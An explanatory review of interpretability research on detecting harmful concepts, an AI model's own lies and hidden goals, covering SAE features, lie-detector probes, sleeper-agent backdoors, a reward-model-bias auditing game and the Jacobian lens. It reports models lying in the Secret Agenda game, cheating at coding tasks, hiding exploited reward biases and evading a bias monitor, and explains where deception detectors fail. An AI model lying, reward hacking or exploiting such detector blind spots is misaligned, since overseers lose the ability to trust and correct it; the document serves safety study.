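To find them, they started with 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contains a concept, and the other is a version that a language model rewrote to remove it while changing as little else as possible. In one pair, "terrorist organizations" have taken over a military camp in a video game, and in the rewrite "enemy forces" have. A feature that represents terrorism should fire on the first and stay silent on the second. For each feature they computed

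$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{C + D}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{n}$$

where $C$ is the number of original queries on which the feature fires, $D$ is the number of rewritten ones and $n$ is the number of pairs. They kept features with precision above 0.75 and recall above 0.2 in at least one of more than 70 risk categories. Suppose a category has 100 pairs and a feature fires on 30 originals and 6 rewrites. Its precision is 30/36, or 0.83, and its recall is 0.3, so it passes. A feature that fires on every original and on 90 rewrites fails, because its precision is only 0.53.

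Weng and colleagues set a low bar for recall because they expected most features to represent a narrow part of a category. For example, a feature for one kind of insult should not activate on most insults.

A reasoning model then read examples of text that activated each feature at several strengths and wrote an explanation. A second model tested each explanation by using it to predict which segments of a query would activate the feature. Weng and colleagues got the best results with explanations from DeepSeek-R1, one of three models they tried. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged about 0.33, and about 80% of features scored above 0.2, the threshold they use for calling a feature interpretable. That threshold is lenient, and many of the 1,758 explanations must be loose descriptions of what their features do.

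In these pairs, a rewrite that removes an insult usually removes the swear word too, so a feature that detects a swear word passes as easily as one that represents hostility. Some of the features clearly detect specific text, such as the web addresses of adult sites. The catalogue also has little on deception, which is not one of its four domains. Weng and colleagues leave for later work the study of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different aim.

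### Why call safety a low-frequency domain?

Weng and colleagues catalogued 1,758 safety features. In the SAE that yielded the most, 1,160 of the 20,480 features, more than one in 18, qualified as safety features. These counts are high for concepts claimed to be infrequent, but the team trained its SAEs on queries and answers about the four domains, so violence and pornography were common in the training text, whatever their frequency in ordinary text.

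Weng and colleagues assume that safety concepts are rare, describing safety as "a small subspace with infrequently appearing concepts". They use this assumption to explain why the number of safety features they found in one layer varied so much with $k$, the fixed number of features their SAEs keep active on each token. They found 366 safety features with $k = 20$, 1,160 with 200, 775 with 500, 264 with 1,000 and none with 2,000. They suggest that as $k$ increases, the dictionary spreads its features over common concepts and leaves fewer for the small safety subspace.

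They tested the idea in a toy model with activations of 20 numbers and a dictionary of 40 features. To represent the rarity of safety concepts, they multiplied the loss on safety data by 0.1. The number of features that fired only on safety data again peaked at an intermediate $k$. Because they built the rarity in, the toy model can show what might happen if safety concepts are rare, but it can't show that they are. The main experiment also suggests a cause other than frequency. The SAEs with different values of $k$ had the same dictionary size and the same kind of training text, yet the count of safety features ranged from 1,160 to zero. Someone who had trained only the SAE with zero safety features might have concluded that the concepts were too rare to find.

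Still, the claim makes sense for narrower topics. Some of the adult-content features are for slang terms for sex workers, and others are for Chinese phrases that hint at adult content. One of the query pairs in the politics domain is about a single religious group, the Almighty God Church. Topics like these may well be rare in ordinary text even though sex, politics and religion are not.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly this happens. Take a theme with 100,000 mentions per billion tokens, slightly more than "lie" has in Project Gutenberg, and divide it into 2,000 subdivisions. If they are equally common, each has 50 mentions per billion and falls below the threshold of 83. If they follow Zipf's law instead, the subdivision ranked $r$ has

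$$f_r = \frac{100{,}000}{8.18 \, r}$$

mentions per billion, where 8.18 is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/2000$, which makes the total come out right. The most common subdivision then has about 12,200 mentions and the 147th has about 83. Fewer than 150 of the 2,000 subdivisions pass, but together they account for about two thirds of all mentions of the theme. So a dictionary could cover most of what people write about a subject and still lack a feature for more than nine in ten of its subdivisions.

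The features for biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet are fairly consistent with this pattern. The smallest dictionary has a general feature for them. The largest has features for terrorist use, the accidental release of dangerous agents, smallpox, and making viruses more transmissible. It also has at least three features with almost the same label, such as "Biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons" and "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". If these labels are accurate, several features represent nearly the same common idea, which is the kind of waste that Michaud and colleagues describe.

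### Reading harm and refusal from activations

Harm is mostly easy to read from a model's activations, as expected if it is a common theme. The most productive Safe-SAIL dictionary had 406 features that each fired on the original query but not on its rewrite in more than a quarter of the pairs. A detector could combine many such features, so it would not depend on any single one.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which Weng and colleagues cite, suggests that refusal is even simpler. A standard way to find such a direction is to average a model's activations on harmful requests and subtract its average activations on harmless ones. This method needs no dictionary, so the frequency threshold doesn't apply. Harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts, though, because a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still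 answer it, or refuse a harmless request by mistake.

The two concepts seem to be connected inside Claude. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for instructions to make methamphetamine and estimated which features contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply. The top one was a general harm feature that also fires on text about credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. A broad, common feature apparently helped the model refuse a narrow request.

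Weng and colleagues traced a similar path through Qwen for a request about selling a child for sex. Features for single words were active in early layers, features for sexual exploitation and trafficking in a middle layer, and a feature for content that requires moderation in the last layer. The model then refused. This single case shows that the features were active before the refusal, but not that they caused it.

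Simple methods can still fail when examples are scarce. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts for which a dictionary feature could steer Claude, and tried to build a direction for each by subtracting activations on one or two contrasting examples. For gender bias and agreement, the directions worked about as well as the features. They failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The researchers acknowledge that more examples might well have fixed this. Most of these five concepts are common themes, so the directions probably failed because one or two examples also differ in many irrelevant ways.

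A feature can also fail to activate on a well-known example of its own concept. Weng and colleagues asked Qwen about 20 adult websites and found three features that tracked whether the model recognised them. For OnlyFans, the model confidently gave the right category, but all three features barely activated, so a monitor that used only those features would have missed it. The model must have used some other representation, perhaps because people write about OnlyFans in many contexts besides pornography.

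Language makes a larger difference. When Weng and colleagues put the request about selling a child to Qwen in Hindi, the model complied. The activation of one feature for sexual exploitation and trafficking fell from 0.62 in English to zero in Hindi, and that of another fell from 0.47 to 0.18. They conclude that the model doesn't properly understand these concepts in Hindi, and link this to how little some languages appear in training text. One prompt is weak evidence for that, but it suggests that a topic common in English may be rare in another language for the same model.

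## Does a deception feature fire when the model itself deceives?

Lying is a common topic in human writing, and dictionaries contain features for it. Those features can help catch a lying model only if they also activate when the model itself lies.

A bookkeeper in a novel might steal from his employer and tell her that the accounts balance. The text would contain several signs that he is lying, such as the theft itself, his nervous manner and perhaps a remark from the narrator. Representing deception would help a model predict what comes next in the story. By contrast, a coding agent asked to repair a program might report that all tests pass when three still fail. Nothing in that report is about deception. The same words would be honest if the tests had passed, and a reader would have to run the tests to know.

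To represent its own deceit, the agent would have to combine the fact that the tests failed with the fact that it is about to write that they passed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the term "strategic deception" for a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To meet that definition, the agent would also have to be trying to influence what its user believes. It might represent all this with the same feature it uses for lying bookkeepers. But it might also write the false sentence without representing it as deceit, for example because reports of finished work usually end by saying that the tests passed.

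### The Secret Agenda game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler, whose players belong to hidden factions, to get models to lie clearly and often. The model receives a ready-made transcript that stops in the sixth round. It is told that it is the Fascist leader and wins if the other players elect it president. Two players then ask it directly which side it is on. The model is also told that the rules forbid lying in speeches, but that nobody can check and the new president can pardon the offence.

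All 38 models in the study lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials. The rates for individual models mean little because some models had as few as two trials. The prompt opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, so DeLeeuw and colleagues don't claim that the lies were spontaneous.

They then checked whether features whose automatic labels mention deceit fired on the lies, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The deception features were also inactive on some transcripts from an older experiment, in which a model playing a stock trader hides an insider trade from its manager.

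Changing the features did not stop the lies either. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried more than 100 features in a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, using a version of the game about snails and slugs to avoid politics. Whether they turned a deception feature fully down or fully up, the model, playing the leader of the slugs, still claimed to be a snail. The same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features at once did sometimes prevent the lie, but the model then barely made sense. Turning up a feature for people falling for tricks could also make the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered truthfully. Some deception features may therefore contribute to lying even if the model can lie without them.

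The small size of the Gemma dictionary, only about 16,000 features, weakens these results as evidence against deception features. If the frequency rule from Claude also holds for Gemma, a concept would need to occur about 62,500 times per billion tokens to have a 50% chance of getting its own feature. That is roughly how often "false" occurs in Project Gutenberg. A dictionary that small could include a feature for lying in general, but is unlikely to include one for something as specific as a model's lies about its own role.

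The labels are also doubtful, and DeLeeuw and colleagues suspect them too. The rules of the game discuss deception at some length, so a good deception feature should fire on the prompt even if the model then tells the truth. Unless the researchers looked only at the model's reply, the inactive features probably represent something narrower than their labels suggest.

A second experiment, which did not use the labels, ran Llama on 149 versions of the insider-trading scenario and compared dictionary activity between runs where the model made the trade and runs where it refused. The two groups separated clearly, but the features that differed most were for quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and code that executes trades. These features distinguish trading from refusing to trade and may have nothing to do with deceit.

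### Adding up 1,598 features

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports much better results from features with similar labels. It introduces DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations in which an assistant has some information and a user asks about it. Each conversation has an honest answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The honest answer admits the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

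For one detector, Cundy and Gleave picked 1,598 SAE features whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" and "deceit". They recorded each feature's highest, lowest and average activity over an answer, then trained a logistic regression on these values. A logistic regression is a classifier that adds up its inputs with learned weights. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.903. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

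Their main detector was a linear probe that used the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B instead of SAE features, and its AUROC was 0.993. It caught most of the lies when set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the honest answers, and about 90% of the lies when set to flag 1%. Catching more than 99% of the lies meant flagging over 10% of the honest answers. How serious that is depends on how often models lie in real use. The probe also beat the SAE detector when both had only 300 training examples, which is where preselected features should have helped most.

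So why did individual deception features fail in the game while 1,598 of them did fairly well here? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose there are $n$ independent features with normally distributed activity, and each is slightly more active on lies, by $d$ standard deviations. A detector that adds them all up has

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(d\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $d = 0.046$, a single feature has an AUROC of 0.513, which is almost useless, while 1,598 of them together reach 0.903. Real features overlap, so they would need larger shifts than this. But a researcher who watches a handful of features can easily see nothing while a classifier that combines hundreds finds a clear difference.

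The two studies also measured different things. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the lies in DolusChat, and Llama only processed them. When an answer denies an incident described a few lines earlier, Llama could represent the contradiction in much the same way as it would represent the bookkeeper's lie in the novel. The score of 0.903 is therefore good evidence about lies that a model reads, but weak evidence about lies that it tells.

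The result also doesn't confirm that the labels are right. The classifier learned its weights from the examples, so a feature could be useful to it even if the label was wrong. Randomly choosing 1,598 features might have worked nearly as well, which would suggest that lying slightly changes the activations of many unrelated features.

### The word that Claude could not forget

The Anthropic team that trained the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries examined an untruth that the model itself produced. When they asked Claude to forget a word, it replied that it had, although it couldn't because the word was still in the conversation. Just before the reply, one of the active features was one that usually fires on text about people facing internal conflicts or dilemmas. When the team held this feature at twice its highest observed value, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really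 forget. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

In this case, a feature for inner conflict was active when the model said something untrue, but nobody would have found it by searching for "deception". The secrecy feature in the Secret Agenda game is similar. Claude 3 Sonnet also has a secrecy feature, and when the team held it at five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret. Lying often involves being torn or having something to hide, so features for these may be active when a feature for deception is not. They would not detect deception reliably on their own, since people also face dilemmas and keep secrets for honest reasons. A chat about whether to report a friend's shoplifting, for example, would probably activate the conflict feature.

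All of this evidence comes from one prompt. The team found the feature by reading through the active features, and a search like that will often find something that looks relevant. The steering result is better evidence that the conflict feature mattered, although amplifying an honesty feature might make Claude more candid whether or not it had been hiding anything. It is also debatable whether Claude lied, since the user had asked it to forget and it may simply have played along.

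### Probes and new kinds of lie

Researchers who distrust feature labels can instead train a probe on examples of lying. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this in 2025. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how Apollo trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceived without being told to, including the insider-trading scenario. Cundy and Gleave report that these probes had an AUROC of up to 0.99 and caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate.

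Later tests were less encouraging. Liars' Bench (2025) is a collection of lies that open models produced themselves, with different reasons for lying and different subjects. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), the benchmark showed that detectors which work on one kind of lie often fail on another, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. Apollo's probes were among the detectors that could fail.

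Moustafa and colleagues ran their own tests on four sets from the benchmark, using the model Mistral Small 3.1. They trained one linear probe on other examples of honest and deceptive answers. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half. These are the AUROCs about two thirds of the way through the model:

| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same set |
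|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself, such as whether it is an AI, after an instruction to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it has been trained to keep secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Over both layers that they tried, the averages were 0.47 and 0.93.

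The score of 0.13 is far below 0.5 because the probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive in 87% of pairs. A researcher who knew to reverse the probe would have had a fairly good detector. The activations clearly differed between lies and honest answers, but in the opposite direction from the one the probe had learned. One possible reason is that the lies in this set are denials of dangerous knowledge, which resemble the cautious refusals of a well-behaved assistant.

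The right-hand column probably overstates how well the probes detect deception. Its probes use activations from a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. In a dataset where every lie is a denial, such a probe could score perfectly by recognising denials.

Detector performance also depends heavily on whether the model was told to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for activation detectors on DolusChat with two Llama models. When the researchers split the lies by origin, the detectors separated instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly but barely recognised spontaneous ones. Training on the model's own answers did not change this. The detectors may therefore have learned much of their signal from the effect of an instruction to deceive, which would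 be missing if a model deceived on its own initiative.

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In some settings, models denied abilities they had. In others, they agreed with a user's mistake or contradicted facts they had stated correctly under neutral questioning. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied in a given conversation. Unlike probes, these detectors use the whole model to judge a conversation, but they also have to recognise kinds of lie that were not in their training data.

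Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On kinds that Hopkins and colleagues left out of the training data, the AUROC was only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training on more kinds of lie together did not help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

### Is there a rare feature that nobody has found?

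One explanation for all these failures is that a model has a feature for its own deception, but it fires so rarely that no dictionary has captured it. This is at least plausible, since ordinary training text contains hardly any of the model's own lies.

If dictionaries miss a deception feature because deception is rare in their training data, probes should do much better, since their training data can contain as many lies as honest answers. A probe that found the feature should also work on new kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues balanced their data this way, but their detectors still transferred poorly. If one strong signal marked every kind of lie, the detectors should have had a good chance of learning it from thousands of varied examples.

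A classifier uses whatever separates its training examples most easily, so a probe trained on flattering lies may have learned to detect an agreeable tone instead of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on examples where the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, a model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while a wrong answer, 11, appears in square brackets. A probe that has learned to recognise obedience will rate 11 as the honest answer. The other two tests made the false answer more likely than the true one, or gave the model a character who privately believes something false. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

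Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding correct and incorrect answers that conflict with instructions. It passed all three tests and had the best overall results. So the earlier probes had missed a usable direction in the activations because their training examples were poor. The direction was not rare, since simple facts were enough to find it. But it marks statements that contradict what the model would normally say. It does not show whether the model is trying to mislead anyone, so a rare feature for deceit could also exist.

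If SAE dictionaries lacked the feature needed to detect deception, a probe on raw activations should clearly beat one on dictionary features. Cundy and Gleave's probe on raw activations scored 0.993 and their SAE detector 0.903, but the SAE detector used only the features with suitable labels. Moustafa and colleagues found that passing Gemma 2 activations through an SAE before training their probes made little difference to performance, which is some evidence against a missing feature. It would be stronger evidence if the probes had transferred well, because two detectors that both fail on new lies will perform similarly whatever the dictionary contains.

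A more direct test would be to train an SAE on many conversations in which the model lies. The studies here all used ready-made SAEs. Training on chat data improved the results for refusal and might do the same for deception, but only if models represent different lies in a similar way.

### Many kinds of lying

A deception feature may not fire when the model itself deceives. Smith and colleagues expect that simpler kinds of deception each have their own mechanism. They compare this with a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another, and an opponent may learn to expect them. But no part of the program needs to represent a discovered attack, because the search produces each one separately. A model's lies could likewise follow a pattern without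 sharing any feature.

On this view, detectors should do well on any kind of lie they were trained on, and transfer should depend on how similar two kinds look. Hopkins and colleagues found something close to this. A detector trained on cases where a model denied an ability also worked when a model chose bad chess moves on purpose, presumably because both involve a false claim of inability. Detectors for one form of flattery worked reasonably well on others. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. The gap between 0.47 and 0.93 in the Liars' Bench tests is also consistent with this view. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* cites a study by Natarajan and colleagues, which found that types of deception can have different representations, although some overlap heavily.

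Some of these cases may involve no representation of deceit. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' settings, a model learns from examples that the answer with a star beside it is correct. It then picks a wrong answer because of the star and justifies it with plausible reasons about the subject. The researchers suggest that the process that writes the justification may have no access to the real reason for the choice. If so, the model is making up an explanation without representing it as false, and a detector has no representation of deceit to find.

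*Rift* (2026) provides the best evidence for a shared representation. Its detector, built on Qwen, also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so *Rift* described each one by its similarity to 48 reference examples that all the models shared. The detector also worked across languages, even after the honest prompts in those tests were padded to match the longer prompts that asked for a lie. But these were lies on request, which other detectors also catch easily. Models could represent an instruction to lie in similar ways and still have several different ways of lying without one.

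Very large models can recognise many kinds of lie with no special training. When Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B about lies in its own conversations, its AUROC was 0.98–0.99. But models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. That suggests they were judging the transcript as they would judge a story about somebody else, rather than drawing on a general representation of their own deceit. A reader can tell from the text that the bookkeeper is lying, and a model can do the same with a transcript that contains enough clues. This skill would not help with the coding agent's report if the failed tests were missing from the transcript.

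### Are the labels right?

Poor transfer could also come from examples that are labeled as deception but aren't. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty.

Some deceptive behaviour is a reflex, such as an opossum playing dead. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications in more critical language when the applicant came from a disfavoured country, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The monitor did not detect the bias. The model might have planned to evade the monitor, but it might equally have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly, and the summaries would look the same either way.

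Role-play is another source of doubt. In an example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a secure site has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it wrote the scene as fiction, describing the agent snapping to attention. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real users.

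A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The effect was much weaker when they only asked it to pretend to be Qwen. If the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, its answer was false but sincere. This matters for Liars' Bench because one of its sets consists of models making false claims about themselves.

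These objections apply to the Secret Agenda result, because the user sets up a game, casts the model as a hidden villain and tells it to win at any cost. A model that then claims to be a Liberal is doing what the user asked, and the other players are fictional. If deception features represent an attempt to mislead a real person, we should expect them to stay inactive here, as they did. The insider-trading scenario has a similar weakness, because the model plays a trading bot with an elaborate persona. Apollo's success on it may therefore show transfer from one kind of acting to another.

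Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their examples with full information about each case, and about a quarter of the labels changed. Transfer remained poor with the corrected labels, so simple mislabelling is not the whole explanation. But the review did not address Smith and colleagues' objections, because GPT-5 was told to compare each answer with the evidence and not to infer intent. A false answer given by reflex or while playing a role could therefore still count as a lie.

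Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as anything that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. They deliberately include role-play, such as when the model plays a conspiracy theorist, because the user sees the same false claim either way. This definition is sensible for detecting misinformation, and it avoids guessing at intentions. It is less useful for catching a model that deceives its developers, since such a model could mislead them using only true statements.

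The results are more consistent with a mixture of different kinds of lying and doubtful labels than with a rare feature that nobody has found. Probes separate lies from honest answers very well within most of the datasets tested, which would be surprising if the signal were faint or missing. They fail when the kind of lie changes. However, if few of the examples were strategic deception, the experiments provide little evidence about whether models have a feature for it.

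Better examples are hard to obtain. Researchers could keep only the cases where a model states in its written reasoning that it intends to deceive, but a detector might then learn to recognise such statements and miss models that deceive without making them. Training a model to hold a known false belief or a hidden goal raises doubts about what it believes afterwards. Smith and colleagues suggest testing how a model's behaviour changes in closely related situations. If the coding agent reports success only when its user can't run the tests, and admits the failures when the user can, the false report is less likely to be a reflex. If probes trained on many varied cases like this still failed on new ones, incorrect labels would be a much less likely explanation.

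## Are a model's hidden goals stored as rare features?

Unlike a lie, a hidden goal may never appear in the text, because a model can pursue it through answers that each look ordinary. Suppose the system that scores a model's answers during training happens to score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and the model learns to add chocolate to every recipe. Training could have stored this new goal inside the model in two quite different ways.

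The model might have created a new direction for the goal, one that ordinary text never activated because nobody had written about this model and its scoring system. A dictionary trained on ordinary text would then have no feature for the goal, however large the dictionary was. Or the model might have assembled the goal from common concepts it already had, such as reward, bias and chocolate. Only the places where those concepts were active would then be unusual. For example, a feature for rewards would be normal in an essay about dog training but strange at the start of a recipe for banana bread. In that case, a dictionary trained on ordinary text would already contain the features a researcher needs, and the hard part would be noticing that a familiar feature is active where it shouldn't be.

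A model may also have no hidden goal. If it adds chocolate to recipes and asks users for tips, it could have two separate habits rather than one goal behind both. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that calling a system goal-directed describes only how well a formal model of a decision-maker fits it. It also points out that behavioural tests and probes both assume goals can be listed and specified, which may not be true.

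### Probes on backdoored models

Early results suggested that hidden intentions are easy to detect. In 2024, Anthropic researchers studied "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to have a backdoor. Such a model behaves well until a particular trigger appears in the prompt, then writes code with security flaws or insults the user. The researchers built detectors by taking a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracting the model's activations for the answer "no" from those for "yes". These detectors reached AUROCs above 0.99, although the question contains no information about the trigger or the behavior it sets off.

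This result fits the idea that hidden intentions consist of common concepts, since the direction came from everyday words. It also shows that a rare trigger can produce a strong signal. A backdoor's designer can make the trigger as obscure as they like, but once the trigger appeared, these models represented their coming misbehaviour very prominently.

Sleeper agents' hidden goals may be unusually prominent in their activations. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), in which Apollo Research described its own deception probes, suggests that simple probes may have worked on sleeper agents because those models were too simplistic. Their training taught them a single switch between two behaviours, so a strong signal for that switch is not surprising. A comment on a forum post about *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites later work claiming that simple probes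 do not generalise to deception that nobody intended to train.

### The 2025 auditing game

Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model can learn to exploit those mistakes. In 2025, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to do this and to hide it, then asked others to work out what was wrong with the model.

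Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor, were not. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences without disclosing why.

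Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who released a public replication of the model, note that three of the four human teams that investigated the original found its objective, but success depended crucially on access to the training data. AI agents later played the same game with SAEs and could win only when the SAE's training text included the documents about the Oxford study.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an SAE on generic text only. Agents that used it found features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for reward-model bias itself. In this case a hidden goal does look like a rare feature, at least in the sense that an SAE trained on generic text has no feature for it. Ordinary text often mentions chocolate but rarely discusses the known flaws of reward models. Adding the synthetic documents to the SAE's training text makes that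 idea more frequent, and a usable feature appears. However, someone auditing a real model would not know which documents to add.

### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines a model with the same hidden objective, using a tool that needs no dictionary. The tool, called the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

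Take the activation $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Nudge one of its numbers slightly, and record how much each number in the final layer's activation changes, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these sensitivities. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

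$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

If increasing a number by 0.01 raises another number in the final activation by 0.02 in one context and has no effect in a second context, the sensitivities are 2 and 0, and their average is 1. Averaging preserves a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word, but dilutes effects it has only in a particular context.

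Every language model already has a matrix $W_U$ that turns its final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The lens multiplies an activation by the average Jacobian, rescales the result in the usual way (norm), and applies $W_U$. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

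The researcher sorts the vocabulary by these numbers and reads the top of the list. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies $W_U$ directly. This works fairly well in the last few layers but less well in earlier ones, where the model uses different directions for the same words.

Unlike a dictionary, the lens has no frequency threshold. The Jacobian measures the effect a nudge would have, so a concept can get a lens direction without occurring in any of the 1,000 prompts.

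### What the lens found in two misaligned models

Gurnee and colleagues tested the model that exploits reward-model biases on neutral prompts ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts that touch on one of its biases (a request for a banana bread recipe) and questions about the model itself. They applied the lens at the start of each response. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 in all three categories, most often when a bias was relevant, alongside expected words such as "assistant" and "chat". Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the hidden objective. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, even in the misaligned model.

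The other model came from experiments on reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score on a task. Its developers trained it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, and then with reinforcement learning on real coding environments. It learned to cheat often and also began to misbehave in broader ways that nobody had directly trained. Later safety training made it behave well in chats, but not in longer coding tasks.

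Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests. One was for a program to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on. When they made the response begin with "I" and read the lens at that word, the list included "fake", "secretly", "fraud", "trick" and "hidden". A normal model's list had "code", "request" and "prompt". On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of the misalignment.

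These are common concepts in unusual places, as the second way of storing a goal predicts. But the words already appeared after the model had read the documents, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal and safety training partly weakened it, so the signal seems related to the misbehaviour. Some of it may still reflect what the model had read about cheating rather than an intention to cheat.

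The researchers also knew what they were looking for and counted the words that matched. An auditor who didn't know might well overlook "reward" and "bias" in a list of two dozen words. Neel Nanda replicated some of the paper's findings on an open model, in the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* cautions that it is easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis of results like these.

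### The lens can only find common words

The lens has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, most of which are common words and word fragments, so it uses common words to describe whatever it finds. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A goal with no common name might appear as a scatter of loosely related words or not at all. Finding "reward" and "secretly" is therefore not evidence that hidden goals consist only of common concepts, because the lens can only return common words.

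Even a clear reading does not settle how the model stores its goal. Gurnee and colleagues took the model's representations of ordinary concepts and approximated each one by a sum of up to 16 lens directions. That sum accounted for only 6–7% of a typical representation's variance. A goal could work the same way. Suppose training creates a new direction $\mathbf{g}$ of length 1 that overlaps slightly with the lens directions for two words:

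$$\mathbf{g} = 0.18\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{reward}} + 0.18\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{bias}} + 0.967\,\mathbf{u}$$

If $\mathbf{v}_{\text{reward}}$, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{bias}}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the two word vectors account for $2 \times 0.18^2$, or about 6.5%, of the squared length of $\mathbf{g}$. The lens would list "reward" and "bias", just as it would for a model that only combined two old concepts, but most of the goal would lie along $\mathbf{u}$, which doesn't correspond to any word.

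Averaging over contexts introduces another bias. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the lens favours coherent directions, roughly those along which a small change grows as it passes through the model and has a consistent effect. The lens is worse at detecting a direction that matters only under a rare condition. If such a direction promotes a word with sensitivity 5 in one context out of 1,000 and has no effect in the others, its average sensitivity is 0.005.

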